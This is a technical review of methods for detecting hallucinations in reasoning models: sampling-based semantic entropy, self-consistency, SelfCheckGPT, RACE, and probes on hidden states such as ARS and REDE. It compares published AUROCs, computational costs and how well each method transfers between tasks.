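The set-ups look almost identical. Both groups, which share an author, took the model's most likely answer, had Qwen3-32B judge it, kept 25% of the questions for testing, and ran RACE in the mode that summarises the reasoning steps automatically. One group's prompt told the model to answer concisely, and the other's also told it that it was an expert in factual questions. Fang and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. For semantic entropy, the ARS paper specifies ten samples at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Fang and colleagues say only that they used multiple samples.

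Sampling error accounts for much of the disagreement. If a test set has about 204 questions (a quarter of 817), half the answers are wrong, and the true AUROC is 70, the standard error is about 3.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 7 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such results is about 10 points. Both margins are wider if right and wrong answers are less evenly balanced, and averaging over seeds may narrow them somewhat. The 11-point gap for semantic entropy is therefore only just outside the margin. The 13-point gap for RACE is harder to attribute to chance, and nothing in the published settings explains it.

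Some detectors' results vary widely between the two splits of the ARS paper, even within one group's code. EigenScore rose by 13 points, and HaloScope fell by 24 to 34, well below guessing. HaloScope uses a validation set, here only 100 questions, to decide which direction of its score means "hallucinated". It may have picked the wrong direction, in which case reversing it would turn the 34 into 66. With swings this large, a lead of five or ten points in either table is weak evidence that one detector is better.

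The low scores also don't establish that reasoning made semantic entropy less accurate. It averages about 56 over the sixteen results in the two papers' main comparison tables, which cover several kinds of task and two models. Farquhar and colleagues reported a much higher 79 for short answers, but they used different models, questions and labels. TruthfulQA is also particularly hard for semantic entropy, because models tend to repeat misconceptions in every sample. The method might have scored just as badly if Qwen3-8B had answered without thinking, but neither table includes that condition.

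## Sampling several traces and comparing them

Sampling methods are a natural choice for reasoning models because most of the uncertainty lies in which trace the model writes. When several traces end in different answers, they reveal uncertainty that is hidden in a single trace.

The hard part is choosing what to compare. Researchers can compare whole traces, final answers or individual claims, and each choice causes problems that don't arise with one-sentence answers.

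### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps.

1. Sample. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. Only the random choice of tokens differs between samples.
2. Cluster. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. The test takes the question into account, which is why "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". Either a general language model or a smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI) makes the judgement. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.
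3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a cluster and the sum runs over all the clusters.

The standard version computes p from the model's token probabilities for each answer, adjusted for length. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each cluster, so it needs only the text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well as the standard version, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) still uses it to help decide when to pass a question to a stronger model.

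Suppose a model solves the pencil problem ten times and answers 282 seven times, 272 twice and 292 once. The clusters have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30.

The score applies to the question as a whole, so a trace ending in 282 and one ending in 292 both get 0.80. The score would also be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong.

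### Voting and sentence-by-sentence checks

Self-consistency uses the same kind of samples to choose an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 traces for each question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. An answer's share of the vote can also serve as a confidence score. In the pencil example, 282 gets 0.7 and 292 gets 0.1, so this score separates two answers that semantic entropy scores alike.

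Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its trace gave an accuracy of 74.1%, no better than a plain vote. The weights didn't help because the model gave its different solutions very similar probabilities, so the useful information was in the agreement between traces.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can find the right answer even if only 30% of traces reach it, provided the wrong traces reach many different answers. If 40% of traces reach the same wrong answer, extra samples only make that answer more likely to win the vote.

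SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks longer text one sentence at a time. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people and averaging 185 tokens. For each passage, GPT-3 also wrote 20 more samples at a higher temperature. The detector compared every sentence of the main passage with every sample. In the NLI version, a sentence's score is the average probability that a sample contradicts it. In the prompt version, a language model labels each sample as supporting the sentence or not, and the score is the share of samples that don't support it, so a sentence that 5 of the 20 samples support would score 0.75.

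Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged sentences are inaccurate as the threshold varies. Random scores would get 73.0. The prompt version reached 93.4, the NLI version 92.5, and GPT-3's own average token probability 83.2. In a harder test, the task was to find entirely false sentences in passages that were not false throughout. The prompt version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scores.

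Biographies suit this method because each sample covers much the same facts, but traces can reach an answer through different steps. The correct step "36 × 10 = 360" doesn't appear in a trace that computes 30 × 12 and 6 × 12 instead. The prompt version would probably count that trace as failing to support the step. The NLI version leaves out the "neither" verdict and uses only entailment and contradiction, so an unrelated trace still adds a more or less arbitrary number to the score.

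### Comparing whole traces

Two traces entail each other only if neither contains a claim that the other lacks, so ten long traces would nearly always form ten clusters and get the maximum score of 2.30.

The problem already appears in outputs much shorter than a reasoning trace. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B's answers to SQuAD questions and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of clusters. Across five question sets, the model averaged 4.1 words per answer. The correlation doesn't prove that length causes more clusters, since a model may also write more when it is unsure. But whatever the cause, discrete semantic entropy is almost constant once there are nearly as many clusters as samples.

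The researchers' alternative drops clustering and uses the similarity of every pair of answers:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ).

Here n is the number of answers, f is the similarity between two of them, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. An answer lowers the score if it closely resembles others and raises it if it doesn't, so two answers that nearly match no longer count as completely different.

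Averaged over the five question sets, the new method had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. For Llama 2 7B, which averaged only 2.3 words per answer, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79. The new method's advantage was larger for Llama 3.1, which gave longer answers, but semantic entropy did no worse on that model than on Llama 2. Summaries and email subject lines give clearer evidence of harm. On these tasks, the researchers scored each method by how much the average quality of the outputs improved as they discarded the ones it rated most uncertain, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding. With quality measured by word overlap, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.14 and the new method 0.26.

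Nguyen and colleagues tested one-sentence outputs and note that paragraphs, mathematical expressions and code would need further work. By default, they measure similarity by word overlap, which would be a serious weakness for traces, because "36 × 2 = 62" and "36 × 2 = 72" share almost all their words, while two correct solutions by different methods may share few.

### Comparing only the final answers

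Comparing final answers avoids the clustering problem but ignores the reasoning steps. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of four sampled answers mention New York City. The traces behind them follow different lines of reasoning and contain false or unsupported claims, but none of this affects a score based only on the answers.

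A more basic problem is that samples can share a mistake. If all ten traces compute 36 × 2 as 62 and never correct it, all ten answer 272, so the entropy is 0 and the vote share is 1. *TrAC* (2026) notes that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a correct answer and to an error that every sample repeats. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), also notes that methods based on disagreement do not control correlated error.

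Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, examined how common such errors are on questions that the model could answer, where they should be rare. They selected trivia questions that a model got right in repeated attempts and then changed the lead-in. One version began with a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the cases where the model now gave a wrong answer and measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain answers at the value that misclassified the fewest answers in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

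Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Some of these certain errors recurred when the lead-in changed. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the measure, 16.7% of the questions that produced a certain error under at least one lead-in did so under both. Random sets of wrong answers of the same size overlapped by 2.7%. Across all the models and both question sets, the overlap between certain errors ranged from 7% to 27%, always well above chance.

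When the researchers used certainty scores to decide which answers to withhold, a score based on sample diversity missed more hallucinations than token probability or predictive entropy did. The study tested only short answers from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the lead-ins encouraged errors. It shows that models do make confident, repeated mistakes, but its results can't be used to estimate how often these occur in traces.

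Reasoning seems to reduce the total number of mistakes but make a larger share of them repeat across samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* examined 74,944 samples from five benchmarks and found that reasoning concentrated the wrong answers on fewer alternatives. This hurts voting on problems where the result depends on wrong answers being scattered. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often and reduced the number of those problems by a factor of 2.7.

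An invented example shows how both effects can occur together. Without reasoning, a model gets 270 of 1,000 problems wrong, and on 54 of those it gives the same wrong answer in every sample. With reasoning, it gets 100 wrong and gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 40. Errors that sampling can't catch fall from 54 to 40, but their share of all errors doubles from 20% to 40%. The user gets fewer wrong answers, but the detector's AUROC will probably fall.

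More reasoning can also lower the entropy, but lower entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models reason about the same question in repeated rounds. Semantic entropy over the answers tended to fall from round to round, though it rose on some questions. A correct answer could also turn into a wrong one after several rounds. The paper's analysis assumes that lower entropy makes a correct answer more likely, but that assumption fails when the samples share a mistake.

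Researchers have proposed adding a second signal for unanimous answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* records the average token probability of an answer from the largest cluster, since a model may repeat an error while giving its tokens low probability. This should help less after a long trace, when even wrong answers tend to have probabilities near 100%. *TrAC* instead prompts for the answer again after the trace and measures how well the trace supports it, though a trace that consistently supports a wrong answer could still pass.

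### Comparing claim by claim

When Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to paragraphs in 2024, they considered regenerating each sentence and comparing the results. That didn't work because the new sentences were often about something else. Given the same opening, GPT-4 might describe a person's family in one sample and their profession in another. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about which fact to mention next, even if the model could state each fact correctly.

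They therefore turned each claim into questions:

1. A language model split the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding part of the biography in the prompt.
4. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
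5. They averaged the result over the six questions to get a score for the claim.

They set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers to a question were refusals. They also relaxed the clustering rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

On the 150 claims in the test, this method ranked false claims better than two alternatives: asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and asking it the same question after showing it several brainstormed answers. The second alternative was slightly more accurate once the researchers discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most suspicious. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors was question writing, since some questions missed obvious parts of a claim. The result was an early sign that sampling could work beyond single sentences, but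 it covers 21 short biographies by one model that is now old.

In a trace, the procedure works best on claims that stand alone. For step 3 of the pencil trace, the question would be "What is 36 × 2?" If GPT-4 answered 72 three times, the clusters would hold three answers of 72 and the original 62, giving an entropy of 0.56, which is a weak warning. The entropy would be the same if two of the new answers agreed with the claim and one disagreed. Counting the new answers that support the claim would distinguish the two cases, since the count would be zero of three in the first and two of three in the second.

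Step 4, which concludes that the school bought 422 pencils, is harder to check. If the prompt includes the first three steps, the model will probably add 360 and 62 each time and answer 422. The entropy is then 0, although the claim is false. If the prompt leaves those steps out, the model has to solve the original problem again and may answer 432. That exposes the false claim, but the score can't show that step 4 followed correctly from step 3 and that the error came earlier. Other claims, such as "so the second case is impossible", make no sense without the steps before them.

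The procedure also needs about 20 model calls per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them. A trace with 200 claims would need about 4,000 calls, not counting any entailment checks.

### RACE compares condensed traces

RACE, a method from Wang, Su and colleagues, condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, so that it can include the reasoning in the comparison without using the raw traces. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the condensing, using 2,000 examples. To create these, they had a larger model summarise each training trace six times. They kept only the summaries from which the larger model reached the same answer, then chose a short one whose steps the original trace entailed. On NQ-Open, the condensed traces averaged 85 to 100 tokens.

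RACE then calculates four signals from one main output and five samples. The last column of the table gives the average drop in AUROC, in percentage points, from removing each signal. The average covers five reasoning models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Signal | How RACE measures it | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | the probability that the sampled traces contradict each step of the main one, with more weight on steps that receive more attention from the answer | 2.6 |
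| Answer uncertainty | SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by numerical similarity and adjusts for loose groups | 0.9 |
| Reasoning-answer alignment | the average token entropy of the sampled answers when a model reads them after the main condensed trace | 0.5 |
| Internal coherence | the share of names, places and other entities in the full main trace that are missing from its condensed version | 0.3 |

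The final score is the sum of the four signals, and a higher score is more suspicious. Most of the benefit comes from the signal that measures contradictions between condensed steps, which is close to applying SelfCheckGPT to summaries of the reasoning. For one model, that signal alone scored 79.81, slightly more than the full method's 79.73.

The researchers motivate the sum with an identity from information theory:

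H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q).

Let Q be the question, R the reasoning, A the answer, and I the amount of information the reasoning and answer share. The alignment signal is closer to H(A | Q, R), the uncertainty left in the answer once the reasoning is known, than to −I, which it is supposed to represent. Since H(A | Q, R) equals H(A | Q) − I, it already includes the answer uncertainty H(A | Q), and adding that term again counts it twice. The sum is therefore a heuristic that has to be judged by its test results.

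The tests used TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and HotpotQA. RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of question set and reasoning model. The averages below, in percentages, come from the published results and exclude the full DeepSeek-R1 because some detectors needed probabilities that its interface didn't provide.

| Detector | Five reasoning models | Qwen2.5-14B, answering directly | Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning first |
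|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 59.5 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 69.2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| SINdex | 75.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Comparison of raw traces | 59.9 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| RACE | 79.5 | 79.8 | 82.2 |

Comparing raw traces paragraph by paragraph barely worked on the reasoning models. Adding that comparison to SINdex lowered the AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations, once by almost 16 points. Condensing the traces first made the same kind of comparison useful.

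Semantic entropy and SINdex both scored the final answers, but SINdex was 16 points better on the reasoning models and only 3 points better when Qwen2.5-14B answered directly. Disagreement among the answers was still useful for detection after long reasoning, but semantic entropy failed to capture it. One likely reason is that the reasoning models' final answers were long enough to disrupt strict clustering. The two methods also weight clusters differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. On Qwen2.5-14B, all three established detectors did better when the model reasoned first, which fits the conclusion of Cheng and colleagues that consistency methods are more robust than others.

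According to the paper's abstract, RACE can detect hallucinations even when the final answer appears correct. The experiments don't test this, because every label records whether the final answer matched the reference. Condensing a trace can also remove evidence of a mistake. The model is instructed to leave backtracking out of its summaries, so a condensed pencil trace would probably go straight from 36 × 2 = 72 to 282, without the earlier 62. The results also don't show how much of the score depends on the answers alone, which researchers could test by altering the answers.

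The traces were also fairly short. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and dropped any main output in which a reasoning model hadn't finished thinking by then. This probably removed many of the hardest questions. All four sets consist of factual questions, so the results provide little evidence about long mathematical derivations.

### What ten traces cost

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer. The extra computation is manageable for short answers but much greater for traces, which have many more tokens. The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment averaged 96 characters, and a token is often three or four characters long, so the average answer was about 24 to 32 tokens. The other figures are the average lengths reported earlier for each kind of output.

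| Output | Tokens in one | Tokens in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answer | 24–32 | 240–320 |
| Qwen3-8B trace on TruthfulQA | 2,294 | about 23,000 |
| Smaller model's trace on a hard maths question | about 4,200 | about 42,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 response to a maths problem | about 15,500 | about 155,000 |

Checking one maths answer from DeepSeek-R1 with ten samples would take about 500 times as many tokens as checking a one-sentence answer.

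Comparing the traces adds more computation. Qwen3-8B's traces on TruthfulQA averaged 66 steps, so the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT would need 660 judgements to compare the steps of an average trace with ten samples. If the judging model reads a full trace each time, it would process about 1.5 million tokens. Systems can reduce this computation by reusing their work on each sample.

Waiting time can grow much less than token use, because a processor can generate several samples at once. Using a distilled DeepSeek model on one graphics processor, Wang, Su and colleagues measured 30.9 seconds for a single response and 43.3 seconds with five added samples. RACE's calculations brought the total to 46.2 seconds, 49% more than the single response. A busy service has less spare capacity for parallel samples, so the extra tokens would displace other users' requests.

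Fewer samples may be enough. SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when Manakul and colleagues used 4 samples instead of 20. RACE improved up to about 11 samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that extra samples may add less for reasoning models, because a single long trace may already reveal some of the uncertainty that can be detected in an ordinary model only by repeated sampling.

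### When disagreement is still informative

Sampling is most useful for errors that occur in some traces but not all. If a model makes the same mistake in 70% of its traces and the samples are independent, the chance that ten samples all contain the mistake is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so sampling will nearly always produce some disagreement. That chance rises to 35% if the mistake occurs in 90% of traces, and to 90% if it occurs in 99%. With five samples, the figures are 17%, 59% and 95%. Extra traces therefore help most with errors that are common but not universal, and they are almost useless against a misconception that appears in nearly every trace.

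Experiments on reasoning support the idea that this kind of disagreement is informative. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reasoned about maths questions with images, and a score based on agreement between its answers improved steadily with more sampled traces. Scores based on token probabilities improved less reliably. Semantic entropy also reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the long traces that Lu and colleagues collected, even though some of those traces repeated the same false claim.

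*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a more striking example from a model that answers without reasoning. Qwen 0.5B chose D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which indicates complete certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. The two measurements probably came from different settings, since a model that was certain of D would have produced it almost every time. When a model reasons first, however, low token entropy and high semantic entropy can easily occur together, because each trace can make a different answer look certain.

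Changing the prompt may expose some errors that changing the random seed can't. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, most of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under one lead-in did not do so under the other. Ten samples with one lead-in might have agreed on a wrong answer that samples with a different lead-in would have cast doubt on. Farquhar and colleagues also suggested rephrasing questions as a form of cross-examination. A reasoning model could produce the same ten traces from several wordings of the problem, which would use few extra tokens.

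## Reading the model's internal activations

Sampling ten traces to check one answer takes a lot of compute, and it fails when every sample contains the same mistake. A probe needs only one trace. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. A probe turns one of these lists into a score.

### Choosing a layer, a token and a label

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

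p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the item is wrong. If the hidden state had only two numbers, with h = (1, −0.5), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and p would be 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labelled wrong and low for examples labelled right.

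Researchers disagree about which layer to read. Kossen and colleagues found that middle and late layers worked best, and that middle layers were more often the best when answers were full sentences. They suggest that the last layers are mostly involved in predicting the next token, which in a longer answer often depends more on grammar than on the facts. But Obeso and colleagues read a layer 95% of the way through the model.

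The choice of token depends on when the score is needed. A probe on the last token of the prompt gives a warning before the model writes anything, one on the last token of the answer scores the finished output, and one on every token can flag errors as they appear.

Probes are usually trained to predict whether the answer matched a reference. Some need no references, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the hidden states that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

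To train semantic entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and classed it as high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the class from the hidden state of a single answer, so the finished probe requires no sampling. On types of questions absent from the training data, these probes had AUROCs roughly 0.02 to 0.10 higher than probes trained on correctness, depending on the model. They were still less accurate than semantic entropy and, like it, they miss mistakes that the model makes every time. Even the longer answers in these tests averaged only about 100 characters.

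### What changes when a trace comes first

The last answer token suits short answers because its hidden state can draw on all the preceding text, which is little more than the question and the answer. The label describes exactly the same content.

When a trace runs to several thousand tokens, the same hidden state comes after a long argument for one conclusion. The model may be copying the answer from its last line of reasoning, so the hidden state may show little of any initial uncertainty. The hidden state can also reflect the trace's length, its style and how often the model backtracked. These features may predict errors on the training questions but not on other questions.

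Reading every token of the trace creates a different problem because most tokens have no true-or-false label. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories* adds that a probe trained on the whole trace can fit superficial patterns in the wording.

### Probes for long factual text

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on long outputs. They prompted models for detailed answers about topics such as science, law, medicine and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, which probably included some obscure but true details.

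To audit the labels, the researchers had a person independently check 50 entities. That person agreed with 84% of the labels, though the small sample means a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Those passages were probably easier to check than ordinary model output.

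An entity label often covers more tokens than the error does. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probability p moves away from the label y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The left-hand sum covers all tokens, with a weight cᵢ that is ten times as large for tokens inside entities. The right-hand sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a false date. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the emphasis shifts from all tokens to the highest-scoring one in each entity.

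The researchers also trained probes with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model. These probes are more accurate but can change what the model writes, unless training also penalises such changes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, then Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.719, 0.714 | 0.854, 0.867 | 0.894, 0.905 |
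| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.654, 0.604 | 0.856, 0.873 | 0.896, 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.910, 0.810 | 0.918, 0.948 | 0.965, 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.852, 0.793 | 0.845, 0.864 | 0.885, 0.875 |

The TriviaQA scores somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. The HealthBench scores are more impressive because the training data contained no HealthBench questions.

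The researchers also tested how well detectors transfer between short answers and long ones. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained some linear probes only on trivia answers and others only on long text. On long text, the trivia-trained probes had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than the others, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. On trivia, the probes trained on long text had AUROCs less than 0.05 lower than the trivia-trained ones. Long outputs are therefore the better choice for anyone who can label only one kind of training data.

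Even the best probes would be hard to use on their own. At a threshold that flagged 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probes caught about 70% of hallucinated ones. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever a probe scored a token above 0.5. On hard factual questions, the accuracy of its attempted answers rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it attempted only 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%. Correct answers fell from about 21% of all questions to about 10%.

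Probes also worked on text that a different model had written, usually with an AUROC within 0.04 of their score on the probed model's own text. The probed model has no access to the other model's uncertainty, so much of the signal must come from the text itself and from what the probed model learned about the subject in training.

### What the MATH scores show about steps

The probes were trained on entities such as names and dates, not on mathematical errors, but they still separated correct MATH solutions from incorrect ones with AUROCs of 0.845 to 0.885. For the smaller model, however, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe.

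These scores are little guide to how well the probe judges individual steps. Worked solutions have no labelled entities, so the researchers gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens and compared that with whether the final answer was right. A high score could come from a faulty step, a hesitant word or the answer itself, and the AUROC would be the same. In the pencil trace, a probe that correctly flagged "62" in step 3 would score worse for it, because the trace goes on to reach the right answer. Taking the maximum also gives longer solutions more chances of a high score, and models may write more on problems they get wrong. The solutions came from ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the test doesn't cover the long traces of reasoning models.

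### ARS tests how firmly the model holds its answer

ARS, introduced in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, still focuses on the final answer but changes the representation the probe receives. It assumes that a false answer is often less stable than a true one, so a small disturbance is more likely to change it.

1. The model writes a trace and an answer as usual.
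2. The researchers take the hidden state at the last token of the trace and add random noise to it. The model then continues from the altered state and writes a new answer. They repeat this six times for each training example.
3. The same model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original.
4. A small linear layer learns to map the original answer close to the answers that agree with it and far from those that don't.

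A probe then reads the output of this layer instead of the raw hidden state. Training the layer requires no reference answers, and checking a new answer requires no extra samples.

Adding the noise at the end of the trace worked best. Noise added earlier disrupts the rest of the reasoning, and noise added midway through the answer has less effect because the opening words limit what can follow. Editing the text of the trace was less useful. On TruthfulQA, a supervised probe scored 0.84 with ARS but 0.79 when the researchers masked parts of the trace instead, no better than an ordinary probe. Paraphrasing the trace lowered the score to 0.49.

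Stability is only a proxy for truth. In a direct test on GSM8K, calling an answer true when it survived the noise was right 80.7% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. If the model solved 90% of the problems, calling every answer true would be right 90% of the time. A strongly learned error would also probably survive the noise, just as it survives repeated sampling.

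### REDE removes steps before the probe reads the trace

Fang and colleagues look for the problem in the trace's unhelpful steps, which they divide into irrelevant steps, which add no information specific to the question, and repetitive steps, whose content later steps repeat. Their method, REDE, identifies both kinds by measuring the attention from the final answer token to each step. In traces the researchers had annotated by hand, informative steps received about three times as much attention as irrelevant steps and twice as much as repetitive ones.

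During training, REDE treats the steps with the most attention as informative and those with the least as noise. It learns a projection that gathers the informative steps and scatters the rest. For a new trace, it removes the steps that lie furthest from their neighbours and passes the others to a detector.

With Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a supervised probe did best when REDE removed 70% of the steps, which would leave about 20 of the 66 in an average trace. The choice of steps matters, because removing them at random lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75, while REDE raised it to 0.86. One of four existing methods for selecting steps did slightly better with this probe, at 0.87.

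The table shows how both methods affected a supervised probe and CCS, which is unsupervised. Each figure is an average over four question sets, calculated from the published AUROCs. Only TruthfulQA appears in exactly the same form in both papers, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods.

| Method and model | Supervised probe, before → after | CCS, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ARS, Qwen3-8B | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
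| ARS, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| REDE, Qwen3-8B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| REDE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.76 |

Before any repair, ordinary supervised probes scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on full traces in all eight of Fang and colleagues' comparisons. The ARS paper reports a wider range, from 0.67 to 0.87 in seven comparisons and 0.49 in the eighth, which paired the DeepSeek model with TriviaQA. CCS, which has to find the signal without labels, was much weaker, at 0.53 to 0.69 across both papers. Long traces therefore seem to damage this kind of probe most, and both repairs help it most.

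Both methods improved all of these scores. Some test sets had fewer than 150 questions, so a gain of five points on a single set could be noise, but the average gains for CCS are too large and consistent to be noise. Independent replication would strengthen the case, because a new detector can score very differently when other researchers test it. *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector that measures how much the model's late layers disagree about the next token, and reported state-of-the-art results. In the ARS and REDE papers, the same detector scored only 0.51 to 0.65.

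Neither repair helps find a faulty step. ARS scores only the answer, and REDE is designed to discard steps that the answer no longer uses. In the pencil trace, REDE might well remove steps 3 to 5, which contain every false claim.

### Probing the answers along the way

Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before they settle on one, and each can be marked right or wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these answers to probe hidden states partway through a trace. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each part and mark it. They then trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the end of each part to predict whether the answer was right. In many cases the best classifier was linear.

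The highest AUROC was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Using the probe to stop reasoning once an answer looked reliable cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The signal also appeared before the model had written the answer. With a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a part of the trace. It was 10 points lower halfway through the part and 14 points lower a tenth of the way in.

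In the same study, a probe on the distilled reasoning model did much better than one on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a non-reasoning model from the same family. So reasoning training doesn't always weaken the signal, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training because the two models wrote different solutions.

The next table shows how well the probes for the distilled Llama model transferred to other data. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

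| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH performed almost as well on the other dataset. Probes trained on maths did badly on logic, but a probe trained on logic reached only 0.67 there itself, so the puzzles account for much of the weakness, rather than the transfer. The logic probe even outperformed both maths probes on AIME.

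Calibration worsened more than ranking. On AIME, the average gap between the probe's confidence and the actual rate of correct answers rose from 0.10 to between 0.25 and 0.31 when the probe was trained on another dataset. A threshold chosen on one set of problems may therefore fail on another even when the AUROC does not drop.

### Transfer across domains

Other studies disagree about whether a single direction in the hidden states marks truth in general. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe for each of several tasks and found that the probes generally failed on the other tasks because they relied on nearly unrelated directions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers in six fields of knowledge, tested each one in all six, and reached a similar conclusion about individual neurons.

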